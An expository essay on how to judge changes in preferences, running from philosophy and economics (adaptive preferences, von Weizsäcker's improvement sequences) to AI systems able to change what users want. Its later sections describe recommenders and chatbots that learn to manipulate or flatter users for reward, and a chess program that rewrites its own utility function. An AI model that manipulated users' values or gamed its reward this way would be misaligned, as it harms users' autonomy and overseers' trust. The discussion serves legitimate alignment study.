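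People's preferences about their own preferences can change too. A man who prefers to be child-free may be glad that he has that preference. If he becomes a parent, he may come to prefer parenthood and be glad of that preference instead. Asking which of these higher-order preferences he would prefer to have repeats the problem one level up.

Pettigrew also questions why the higher preference should take priority. Suppose someone loves reality television but would prefer to love Handel. She could try to change her tastes, or she could decide that she is being a snob and stop wishing for different ones. Either would remove the conflict, and nothing about the higher preference makes it more rational to change her tastes.

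### Standards that do not depend on preferences

A standard that doesn't depend on preferences would avoid von Weizsäcker's problem of a measuring rod that changes with the table. Pleasure is one candidate, but what gives people pleasure can differ from what they prefer. In a 2012 review, Luhmann and colleagues found that parents' life satisfaction falls on average and stays below its earlier level for several years. Yet only about a fifth of parents in a 2016 survey by Geißler and Laude regretted parenthood. If we judge by satisfaction, many of the parents with no regrets seem to have chosen badly. If we judge by pleasure, taking the contentment pill would also be a good choice if the contentment felt pleasant.

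If we judge lives by a list of goods such as knowledge, friendship and health, we could condemn the pill. But we might also have to say that a life is good for someone who hates every minute of it. Some philosophers therefore hold that a life is good for someone only if it is worthwhile and the person endorses it. Bykvist points out that the original difficulty returns if preferences have to break the tie between two equally worthwhile lives, as teaching and fiddling may be.

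Some people regard a change of values as a discovery. A new parent may say that holding her baby taught her the importance of family. Pettigrew considers whether we can treat such changes like changes of belief, using the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. By this principle, someone who thinks she is equally likely to be 60% or 70% confident of rain tomorrow should be 65% confident today. In the same way, someone who is certain that parenthood will convince her of its value should already be convinced. But nobody should accept a belief in advance just because a pill will produce it. Pettigrew finds the principle too restrictive. We would have to know which changes of mind count as learning before we could use it here.

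### Wants that shrink to fit

Bykvist could exclude the contentment pill because he counts only preferences that are rational, informed and autonomous. That raises the question of which preferences are autonomous. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the fox loses nothing by going without them. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people resign themselves to, trimming them to what is available without noticing, and contrasts these with deliberate efforts to want less, such as those of the Stoics.

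Elster also distinguishes learning from getting used to something. If a farm worker moves to a city, comes to prefer it and still prefers it after returning to the farm, he has probably learned something. If his preference reverses each time he moves, he has only got used to his surroundings. By this test, if Bykvist's philosopher went back to preferring Oxford, he would have learned nothing about which life is better.

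Amartya Sen worried that a standard based on wants or satisfaction would overlook people who have learned from hardship to expect little. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were generally among the most deprived people in India. The survey asked about health, not preferences, but it suggests that people can stop reporting a deprivation they have got used to.

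Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and apparently did not see this as a wrong until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. She judges such lives by a list of ten capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's surroundings. The list covers what people are able to do, so someone with enough food may still choose to fast.

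Critics think it can be disrespectful to discount what people say they want. Uma Narayan, in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), discusses women in a religious community in Old Delhi who live in seclusion and veil in public. The women complain about some of the restrictions but value the standing these give them, so she thinks it is wrong to treat them as dupes. Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), warns that the idea of adaptive preference makes it too easy to dismiss disabled people who say they are content with their bodies. An outsider who expects a certain life to be bad can treat any satisfaction with it as a sign of resignation.

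Harriet Baber (2007), in *Adaptive Preference*, argues that many of Nussbaum's examples don't involve distorted preferences. Jayamma, a labourer in a brick kiln, accepted lower pay than the men. She may have known that protest was useless, and would have taken equal pay if offered it. In that case, a standard based on preferences already implies that she was badly off.

The charge of disrespect is most serious when someone uses the idea of adaptive preferences to override a person's decision. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), argues that if people seem resigned to their circumstances, that is a reason to talk to them and help them decide for themselves. Offering clean water to villagers who have never asked for it leaves them free to refuse, but taking a woman out of seclusion against her will overrides her decision.

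### When choices disagree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid taking sides between a person's conflicting choices. By their criterion, option x is better for her than option y if and only if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances of the choice, such as its timing or which option is the default.

The criterion can't produce a cycle, provided that she would choose something from any finite set. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If all three are available, she has to choose at least one of them, but whichever she chooses, an option that beats it is available, which contradicts the criterion. The criterion also never overrules her, because no available option can beat one that she would choose. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion that never overrules her settles more comparisons.

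Their examples include a person whose taste for one good varies with circumstances. A simplified version can represent Marshall's music lover. Suppose she scores each option as her other goods plus her hours of music multiplied by d, where d is 1 before she acquires the taste and 3 afterwards.

| Option | Other goods | Hours of music | Score when d = 1 | Score when d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
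| B | 7 | 4 | 11 | 19 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

A and B both beat C, because she would never choose C when either was available. But she would choose A over B before acquiring the taste and B over A afterwards, so neither beats the other. If d rose only to 1.2, A would still score higher than B and so beat it. The criterion no longer ranks A and B once d reaches 1.5, so it is least useful when tastes change a lot.

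This approach can't determine whether the philosopher is better off teaching or fiddling, because he would choose whichever he was used to. It doesn't count education as a loss or the contentment pill as a gain, but it doesn't count education as a gain or the pill as a loss either. It handles Jayamma's case better, since it implies that equal pay is better for her if she would always choose it when it was available, even if she calmly accepts less.

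Bernheim and Rangel defend not siding with either self, using the example of someone who prefers one option in advance and another when the moment comes. Some people trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, while others trust the later one because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. We can't tell from the choices alone which view is right.

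They do allow an analyst to leave out choices that are a poor guide to welfare, for example because someone confused or manipulated the person. If the analyst left out the choices made under the pill, the pill could count as harmful under the criterion. An analyst could also leave out the boy's preference for cartoons, and education might then count as an improvement. But someone who distrusted schools could instead leave out the grown man's preference for novels and reach the opposite conclusion.

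## Can a series of approved small steps show that a change was for the better?

If a man prefers teaching while he teaches and fiddling while he fiddles, comparing his two opinions doesn't settle which life is better. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker points out that the man might refuse to switch all at once, yet approve each step in a series of smaller changes, because his preferences change along the way. If such a series leads from teaching to fiddling and none leads back, von Weizsäcker argues, then fiddling is in a certain sense better.

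Von Weizsäcker published a first version of the theory in 1971, for a world with only two goods. By his account, many theorists believed it couldn't be extended to more goods, so nobody followed it up. He extended it himself in 2005 and set it out at length in his open-access book *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024).

### From Berlin to Paris

Suppose a person keeps consuming the same basket of goods until her preferences settle. Von Weizsäcker calls these settled preferences "induced" by that basket. In his simplest version, which he calls the classroom model, her preferences settle fully after one period.

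A person's preferences are status-quo-adaptive if, whenever she prefers y to x while used to x, she still prefers y to x once she is used to y. In von Weizsäcker's example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. He calls such preferences simply "adaptive", but unlike resigned preferences, they need not involve giving up on anything. Fixed preferences also meet the definition, as do those of someone who prefers whichever of the two cities she lives in. The definition excludes someone who prefers Paris while living in Berlin but prefers Berlin once she is used to Paris.

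An improvement sequence is a series of baskets in which a person prefers each new basket to the last, judging by the preferences the last one gave her. If her preferences are status-quo-adaptive, she approves of each step both before and after taking it. But she may still reject the whole series at the outset.

Marshall's music lover can illustrate this. In von Weizsäcker's example with two goods, a person's tastes follow the proportions he has been consuming. With von Weizsäcker's illustrative strength of habit and equal weight on both goods, the demand formula implies that someone used to F films and C concerts a year will prefer f films and c concerts if F/f + C/c is less than 2.

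| Proposed change | F/f + C/c | Does he approve? |
|---|---|---|
| From 16 films and 9 concerts to 9 films and 25 concerts | 2.14 | No |
| From 16 films and 9 concerts to 12 films and 15 concerts | 1.93 | Yes |
| From 12 films and 15 concerts to 9 films and 25 concerts | 1.93 | Yes |
| From 9 films and 25 concerts to 16 films and 9 concerts | 3.34 | No |

He refuses to make the change all at once but approves each half of it, and when he gets to 25 concerts he doesn't want to go back.

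### Why the steps do not lead back

A series of approved steps would be poor evidence of improvement if it could end where it began. Von Weizsäcker imagines a man whose tastes are anti-adaptive, so that he values a piano more when he doesn't own one. He sells his piano for €500, misses it, and buys a similar one for €700. Then somebody gives him €200. He has approved of every step, but he ends up with a similar piano and the same amount of money he had at the start.

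By Theorem 1, this can't happen to a person whose preferences are status-quo-adaptive and satisfy three conditions called continuity, non-satiation and regularity. The general proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for a special case. This proof assumes that we can measure a person's utility on one scale whatever she is used to, and that a basket gives her at least as much utility when she is used to it as when she is used to a different one.

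Write U(y|x) for the utility of basket y to someone used to basket x, and take an improvement sequence that starts with x₀, x₁ and x₂:

1. U(x₀|x₀) < U(x₁|x₀), because she approves of the first step.
2. U(x₁|x₀) ≤ U(x₁|x₁), because getting used to x₁ doesn't lower the utility she gets from it.
3. U(x₁|x₁) < U(x₂|x₁), because she approves of the second step.
4. U(x₂|x₁) ≤ U(x₂|x₂), because getting used to x₂ doesn't lower the utility she gets from it.

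Her utility after two steps, once she has got used to the result, is therefore higher than at the start, so x₂ can't be the same basket as x₀. Each further step adds two more lines of the same kind, so no later basket can be x₀ either. Bernheim and colleagues use a similar argument to show that their naive person eventually stops changing.

The assumption of a single scale is strong because it requires us to compare a person's utility before and after her tastes change, as Pettigrew does with the ratings of parents. The general proof avoids this comparison by using only rankings, which is why it needs the three conditions.

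### Three options that form a circle

As von Weizsäcker acknowledges in *Improvement Sequences*, a chapter of the book, status-quo-adaptive preferences don't rule out circles by themselves. He gives an example with three options:

| What she is used to | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Each of her rankings is consistent, and she still approves of each move once she is used to the result. When she is used to A, she prefers B to A, and she still does when she is used to B. But she then prefers C to B, and once she is used to C she prefers A to C, so three steps she approved of take her back to A.

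The short proof doesn't apply to her because it assumes that utility rises at every step, and no utilities could do that and still be the same when she got back to A. The language model Gemini may have done something similar when it cycled between personas.

Von Weizsäcker rules out such circles by placing conditions on a person's preferences between baskets of divisible goods. Continuity means that a slight change in the baskets or in her habits doesn't reverse a clear preference. Non-satiation means that she prefers a basket with more of every good. Regularity concerns indifference curves, which join combinations of two goods that she rates equally. Two curves that pass through the same basket but belong to different habits must either be identical or cross only at that basket. A change of habit can therefore make her keener on baskets with more concerts or on baskets with more films, relative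 to that basket, but not both.

Regularity rules out the circle. Suppose A, B and C are different mixtures of films and concerts. If one contained more of both goods than another, she would prefer it whatever she was used to, but no pair in the table keeps the same order in all three rows. The mixtures must therefore run from the one with the most films to the one with the most concerts, with the third in between. She ranks the middle mixture, whichever it is, first under one habit and last under another. Switching from the first habit to the second would make her keener both on having more films and on having more concerts, which regularity forbids.

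The proof for two goods extends this idea to circles of any length. A circle must turn somewhere from steps towards concerts to steps towards films, or the reverse. Under the regularity assumption, she would also approve of skipping the basket where it turns, which gives a shorter circle. Repeating this eventually leaves a circle of two steps, from one basket to another and back, which the definition of status-quo-adaptive preferences rules out.

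With more than two goods, von Weizsäcker must also assume that if a person would approve of going from x to y and then from y to z, some mixture of x and z could replace y as the middle step. He argues that people who resist change shouldn't need a detour to get from x to z. This is plausible for groceries, but less so for careers or religions, since half of one and half of another may be worse than either. People usually can't mix them in any proportion they like, so the theorem does little to rule out circles in the choices that change people most.

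Von Weizsäcker also has a version in which tastes change continuously instead of once per period. He proves that circles are impossible in this version if preferences are "smoothly adaptive", which roughly means that the utility of an unchanging basket never falls while a person is getting used to it.

### A ranking that does not move

Theorem 2 applies when no improvement sequence leads back to its start, preferences are continuous and non-satiated, and a person's long-run purchases depend on her budget and prices but not on her initial tastes. Under these conditions, there is a fixed ranking of all baskets, V, such that an improvement sequence leads from x to y if and only if V ranks y above x. Her preferences are also status-quo-adaptive.

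In the example of films and concerts, V is the number of films multiplied by the number of concerts. It rises from 144 to 180 and then to 225. The music lover approves of a change only if the average of F/f and C/c is below 1. The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, so the product of F/f and C/c must also be below 1. Every step he approves of therefore raises V, whatever he is used to.

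An economist could work out V from what people buy in the long run. If a person with a steady budget settles on y when she could have afforded x, an improvement sequence leads from x to y. Since these sequences never lead back to where they started, her long-run purchases are as consistent as those of someone with fixed tastes. They also respond more strongly to prices than her immediate purchases do. In the example, if the price of concerts relative to films falls by 1%, the ratio of concerts to films rises by about 0.5% at first and by about 1% once tastes have adjusted.

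The ranking shows which baskets a person could reach by approved steps, but being reachable doesn't make them better. Von Weizsäcker connects the two with his Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, a person prefers an improvement sequence to staying where she is, as long as she expects that such sequences never lead back to their start. She knows that her preferences will change on the way, though perhaps not how. Von Weizsäcker considers the axiom a weak assumption, and it is the only place where he compares different preferences by value.

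If we accept the axiom, the theory can settle some cases that Bernheim and Rangel's criterion leaves open. Suppose a boy would approve of moving from cartoons to comics, and later from comics to novels. If no series of steps he approved of would take him back to cartoons, the change would count as an improvement, even though he would have refused the novels at first.

### Does the evidence on habit support the premise?

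People often value things more once they have them. In *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour* (2012), von Weizsäcker cites the endowment effect. Experimenters give coffee mugs to a random half of a class, and on average the owners ask much more for a mug than the others offer. He also cites people's tendency to stick with default options and evidence that past consumption of a good tends to raise present demand for it, as his premise implies in the two-good model.

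The evidence from demand is weaker than it looks, since even sales of milk follow past sales. Von Weizsäcker counts persistence as support even when it clearly has other causes. For example, a household that used a vacuum cleaner last month will probably use one this month because it owns one. He replies that a theory of free choice doesn't need to explain why people choose as they do. That makes the premise easy to confirm, but confirming it reveals little about whether anyone's tastes have changed.

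Some tastes shift away from what people have recently consumed. People who have eaten meat for several days, for example, may want fish. Von Weizsäcker deals with this by measuring consumption over a period long enough to include the whole cycle. This is reasonable for meals, but if the analyst may always choose a longer period, few observations could count against the premise.

He also argues from evolution that people with anti-adaptive tastes would learn from their losses or leave fewer descendants, because traders could keep taking money from them, as with the piano. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, the economist Christoph Vanberg doubts a related argument, that people's behaviour would be completely unpredictable if their preferences were anti-adaptive. He points out that people and institutions often do change unpredictably. Even if they didn't,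 other theories might explain their stability as well as von Weizsäcker's does. The argument from evolution has the same gap, because people whose tastes are anti-adaptive only for trivial things could also avoid the trader's trap.

None of this evidence tests regularity. A mug owner's preferences may fully fit the definition of status-quo-adaptive preferences and still lead them from one career to a second, then to a third, and back to the first.

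### When the end point depends on the start

Theorem 2 assumes that a person's long-run purchases don't depend on her initial tastes. In some models of habit they do, because both abstention and heavy use can be stable. Von Weizsäcker reports that a fixed ranking still exists in such cases when there are only two goods, but he doesn't print the proof, and he makes no such claim for more than two goods.

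A person can then settle at a basket A even though she could afford a basket B that ranks higher under V. An improvement sequence leads from A to B, but its first steps cost more than she has. She could in principle borrow money, follow the sequence to just short of B, and repay the loan with what she saved by stopping there. But she will probably notice that every small change she can afford makes things worse, and stay at A.

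Von Weizsäcker thinks this happens to whole countries. The British, the Germans and the Swiss pay for health care in different ways, and each nation strongly prefers its own system. He suggests that V gives the three systems different ranks, so two of the countries could improve by changing. But he doesn't say which two, and nobody could find out by asking people whether they were satisfied.

He applies the same idea to advertising. He sees no reason to treat people's earlier preferences as their "true" ones, as economists did when they condemned persuasive advertising for distorting them. He asks instead whether the advertising keeps people at a resting point that V ranks below the one they would otherwise have reached. Cigarette advertising may do this, in which case the smoker might need help to follow the route to quitting.

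This gives the theory an advantage over a test of regret, because a life can count as worse under the theory even if the person living it is satisfied. It also makes V harder to discover. If a smoker and a non-smoker have the same budget and each has settled, the smoker's purchases suggest that smoking ranks higher and the non-smoker's suggest the opposite. To find out which ranking is right, an analyst would have to know which steps each person would approve of. The theorem doesn't guarantee that those steps lead away from smoking.

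### From a ranking to a recommendation

Tobacco is also one of Vanberg's examples against the Improvement Axiom. A person may approve of each step towards learning the piano and be glad to start, but refuse to start drinking because she would approve of each step towards heavy drinking. Hammond's sophisticated planner, who never tries the drug, prefers staying where she is to a series of steps she would approve of one by one.

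Vanberg also points out that the axiom alone doesn't support the conclusion, because the axiom is about whole sequences and V ranks single baskets. The conclusion also requires the principle that the end of a preferred sequence is better than its beginning, even if the person disagrees at the beginning. Someone might choose a year of steadily improving holidays over a year of identical ones because she enjoys the improvement, without thinking that the last holiday would have been the best one to start with.

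His most serious objection is about coercion. If V shows what is truly better, then a person who refuses to jump to a higher-ranked basket is making a mistake, and a government might feel entitled to force her. For the music lover, V ranks 1 film and 145 concerts above 16 films and 9 concerts, because 1 × 145 is more than 16 × 9. He would need more than a thousand tiny changes to get there by steps he approves. If the government instead moved him there at once by closing most of the cinemas, F/f + C/c would be about 16, and he rejects any change for which it is above 2.

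Von Weizsäcker wants to protect freedom of choice, and Vanberg replies that this doesn't require a ranking. If what matters is that people choose for themselves, we can let them do so whether or not their preferences are adaptive.

Von Weizsäcker (2017), in *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy*, defends preferences by comparing them to votes. A secret ballot counts regardless of what caused the voter to mark it that way, and a person's choice can likewise be legitimate regardless of what shaped her tastes. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a preference merely because it came from habit. It doesn't answer Vanberg's objection, because a ballot records what the voter wants now, and V can override that.

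Another part of the theory, von Weizsäcker's argument for markets, comes closer to an answer. He expects majorities to reject most changes in advance because they are used to things as they are. He favours markets because an entrepreneur can launch a product that most people would have voted against, and they can come round to it by buying it. If reformers used V only to decide which steps to offer, nobody would have to make a jump against her will, but V would then serve a more modest purpose than measuring welfare.

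Even voluntary steps can be suspect if someone else has shaped the preferences behind them. Von Weizsäcker accepts an influence on people's preferences as legitimate if it has to compete with other influences, and objects to a monopoly. This would rule out a state that controlled all the news, but subtler influences can survive competition. In a 2013 study by Scott Halpern and colleagues, seriously ill patients chose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. Comfort was chosen by 77% of patients when the form had that option already ticked, 43% when life extension was ticked, and 66% when neither was. The researchers then told the patients about the defaults and let them choose again, and only 2 of 132 changed their answer.

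This result supports von Weizsäcker's premise, because people stuck to the option they started with, but it weakens the conclusion he draws from it. Many of these patients would have stood by the opposite choice if the form had been different, so their later approval is little evidence that they chose well. Amartya Sen distinguishes having options from being able to examine one's own preferences. The patients could choose either option throughout, but few seem to have reconsidered what they wanted.

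### An agent that makes every outcome worth 1

Von Weizsäcker's theory is about people. He remarks in the 2017 article that we don't say robots or computers have preferences, "so far at least". What follows is therefore an inference from his definitions, not a claim he makes.

A chess program that sets its utility to 1 for every outcome no longer satisfies non-satiation, because it doesn't prefer having more of everything to having less. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't apply to it and can't show whether the change was for the better. The program also picks its new utility function directly, whereas in von Weizsäcker's theory a person's preferences change only through what they consume.

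We could apply the definition of an improvement sequence without the theorem. By the program's original function, honest play is better than careless play, so it would not approve of a switch to careless play. After the edit, it has no preferences, so it would not approve of any step. If we also allowed steps to which the program is indifferent, the test would permit everything, because the program could install the new function while still playing honestly, then switch to careless play and back again.

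The program could satisfy non-satiation by mixing the constant function with a thousandth of its original one. This would keep its original rankings, and von Weizsäcker's definitions use only rankings, so by those definitions its preferences would not have changed, even though careless play would now barely reduce its reward.

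## By what standard should a designer judge a change that the system itself can cause?

The designer of a chatbot or recommender system can't leave this question open, as someone judging a change of tastes afterwards can, because she trains the system to maximize a number that reflects what users want at a particular time. If the system can change what they want, her choice of number also determines which changes it has an incentive to cause. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight such choices.

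The paper opens with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. If the assistant was trained with her future satisfaction as the reward, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health earns more reward than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

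### A reward function that the system can change

The usual model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward Markov decision process instead has a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" the person could be in. A cognitive state includes her wants, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she rates the system's actions. An action can change the world, the person's cognitive state, or both.

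Each reward function can score any action, including one taken while the person holds a different reward function. The model can therefore represent someone who hates the thought of being manipulated later, even if they would be happy about it then. But it also gives the same action several scores. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

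In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back.

| Bob's outlook | Score for leaving him alone | Score for showing conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system deals with Bob three times, and its reward each time is his rating at that moment. Leaving him alone brings 30. Showing him conspiracies brings −100, then 100, then 100 again, for a total of 100. Training that assumes fixed preferences treats all these ratings as coming from one unchanging Bob, so the second policy looks like one that starts badly and then does well. Converting Bob brings more reward because he is easier to satisfy as a conspiracy theorist, and the system can learn to convert him without anyone intending it.

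A designer might try to remove the ambiguity by treating Bob's outlook as part of the state, with a single rule that gives different rewards in different states. She would still have to decide which outlook to use in scoring each step, and that remains the hard part. Carroll and colleagues prove that once she has decided, she can rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a fixed reward function and the same best policies.

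### What a shorter horizon cures

If the system plans only two steps ahead, converting Bob brings −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone brings 20. Converting him brings 110 less than leaving him alone at the first step and 90 more at each later step, so its total is higher from the third step on.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a predictable world with two reward functions and a change that nobody can undo. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without the change, it will cause the change when its planning horizon is long enough. Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't cover him, but the arithmetic is similar. A short horizon can remove the incentive to cause the change, and it also rules out any manipulation that takes more steps than the system plans for.

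However, a short horizon can leave out the later harm from influencing users. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will use it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn to addict people, so lengthening it can replace one kind of unwanted influence with another.

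Designers can also misjudge how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a recommender picks each video by its predicted effect on watch time for the whole session. It makes only one choice at a time, but the prediction depends on what it will recommend afterwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that if its designers keep retraining it on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the policy that a long-term planner would find.

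### Eight standards for Bob

Seven of the eight standards differ in which of Bob's outlooks they use to score each step, or in which policies they allow. The last uses all his outlooks. The table applies the standards to three steps that begin with Bob's original outlook.

| Standard | How it scores a policy | Leave him alone | Show conspiracies | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment-by-moment reward | By his outlook at each step | 30 | 100 | Show |
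| Final reward | By the outlook he ends with | 30 | 300 | Show |
| Initial reward | By the outlook he starts with | 30 | −300 | Leave alone |
| Natural drift | By the outlook he would have had at each step without the system | 30 | −300 | Leave alone |
| No-influence constraint | Moment by moment, but his outlook must develop as it would have without the system | 30 | Not allowed | Leave alone |
| One-step reward | By his present outlook, for the next step only | 10 | −100 | Leave alone |
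| Privileged reward | By an outlook the designer considers correct, here the original | 30 | −300 | Leave alone |
| Unanimous improvement | Must be at least as good as doing nothing by every outlook he could have | Allowed | Not allowed | Leave alone |

Final reward favours converting Bob even if there is only one step, since 100 is more than 10 and his original opinion has no weight. Carroll and colleagues think the common way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this standard, because people compare answers after reading them. An answer that flatters the reader or hides information can win by changing the person who judges it.

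Moment-by-moment reward, which resembles training recommender systems on clicks, can favour a change that the person would reject both before and after it. Suppose that under her first outlook a person rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0, and under her second she rates them 25 and 20. Under either outlook, being left alone is better by 5. But influence moves her to the second outlook, where both ratings are higher. Over three steps, leaving her alone brings 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping brings 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Adding these ratings makes sense only if both outlooks use the same scale, which Pettigrew also has to assume when he adds up the ratings of parents.

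The other six standards get Bob's case right, if we agree that he should be left alone, but most of them fail elsewhere. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned his preferences, then under initial reward the best policy is to keep him that way. If he happened to stop believing the conspiracies, the system would convert him again. Asking him for his preferences every month might not help, because he would ask for more conspiracies each time.

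Initial reward can even favour changing the outlook it is based on. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he always drinks one less than he aims for. A system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. This raises his score from −1 to 0 by his original outlook, but the score is −5 by his new, anxious outlook.

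Natural drift allows for how people change on their own, but it has a similar weakness. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. Without the system he never tries, so his ambition never fades. Both natural drift and initial reward therefore favour pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, as does one-step reward.

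The no-influence constraint and unanimous improvement avoid pushing him, but mainly because they allow the system to do so little. In both his case and Bob's, the system can satisfy either standard only by doing nothing. Under the no-influence constraint, a therapy chatbot could never change how its users think, which would make it useless. Unanimous improvement is slightly more permissive, since it allows influence that is an improvement under every outlook. For instance, if someone can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, the system may encourage her to pick either, provided that she would consider staying undecided the worst outcome whichever she became.

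How well privileged reward works depends on which outlook the designer chooses. If she considered the conspiracy theorist's outlook correct, showing Bob conspiracy theories would score 300.

### A proof or a survey of cases?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either risk causing unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They argue from examples, which can show that a given standard sometimes fails but can't rule out a ninth standard that works. Their verdicts also depend on their own view of which outcomes are acceptable, and they say that readers may disagree.

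An argument in the paper's appendix comes closer to a general proof. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being left alone 10 and a nudge −100. After exercising, she rates being left alone −100 and a nudge 100. Bob's ratings are the same, and the actions change his outlook in the same way. Any standard that uses only the ratings and the effects of actions must therefore give the same answer in both cases. If the system should nudge Diana but shouldn't convert Bob, every such standard is wrong about one of them.

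The proof covers standards nobody has thought of yet, but it depends on two premises. The first is that the two cases should be treated differently, which someone who thinks the trainer should respect Diana's wish to be left alone can consistently reject. The second is that Bob and Diana are indistinguishable, which is true only because the model leaves out what distinguishes them for us, such as that conspiracy theories are mostly false. Carroll and colleagues reply that designers can't hope to include everything relevant in a reward function. But that is a practical difficulty, and a standard that took account of how a change came about could fall outside the proof.

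The researchers also give the designer a large advantage by assuming that she knows every outlook a person could have and what would cause each one. A real designer would have to estimate all this, so better data alone won't solve her problem.

### Standards for how a change happens

Later proposals add some of the missing information. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would let a system pursue a person's estimated well-being, but only within limits on how it changes her:

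- Her short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values shouldn't come into serious conflict with one another.
- She should endorse the course of events by the preferences she has at the end.
- Her preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
- Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences shouldn't increase.
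- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on factual errors rules out Bob's change but not Diana's, because conspiracy theories would add to his false beliefs and exercise adds none to hers. The demand for later endorsement would protect the reluctant poet but not Bob, who is happy as a conspiracy theorist. Combining several tests therefore has an advantage over judging from one outlook.

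The limit on how far preferences move is less reliable. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between a person's average expected preferences with the system and under the baseline. A system equally likely to push someone strongly towards either of two opposite views would leave that average unchanged, so it would pass. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone is already on a harmful course, such as addiction. They don't say how large any permitted change should be, and expect designers to need further moral commitments to decide. If a system could turn Bykvist's philosopher into a contented fiddler without telling him anything false, whether the change was permitted would depend almost entirely on those unspecified limits.

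Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, applied a standard of this kind to real conversations. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Since nobody can read a person's authentic values from a transcript, they looked for the potential for disempowerment. They see none when an assistant helps a user clarify her own values, and rate it severe when she systematically hands her moral judgements over to the assistant. An assistant with excellent values could still fail this test, because it concerns who makes the value judgements.

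A language model rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of them. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for a problem of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

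Users' approval was a poor guide to these problems. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Yet some users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues also tested a model trained to predict which answers people would find helpful, honest and harmless, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. They acknowledge that people may simply like to defer to an assistant, but training a system on such ratings would do little to discourage disempowering answers.

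### What conversations do to people's values

Experiments have begun to measure how much AI assistants change what people value. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults gave advice on a series of dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their values after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, some discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed AI-written response. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. Both groups had read AI-written text, so the difference came from the conversation.

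*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot changed people's moral judgements, and that the change was still there after 14 days. When people adjust their views to fit in with others, the effect typically fades within about three days. These figures come from different studies, so they don't establish that a chatbot influences people for longer than an equally persuasive person would.

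These two results pose different problems for a designer. If she checks people's values only at the end of a month, she will miss a shift that lasted an hour, though someone may have made an important decision during it. If the shift persists until she checks, the people she asks will already be judging by their new values.

Preferences can also shift towards the assistant itself. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, even when they hadn't chosen the AI in the first place and got no better support from it. A designer who judged the assistant by people's later choices would count this shift as a success, even though better support didn't cause it.

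A designer also cannot rely on people to rate a system lower when it influences them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an assistant that used personal context changed people's behaviour, and they reported feeling more influenced, but they rated it no better or worse. The paper contrasts this with research showing that people trust and prefer flattering assistants even when the advice makes their intentions less constructive. Approval also grew with use in *Tailored to you* (2026), where people found the chatbot more useful and felt closer to it over several sessions, whether or not it was personalised.

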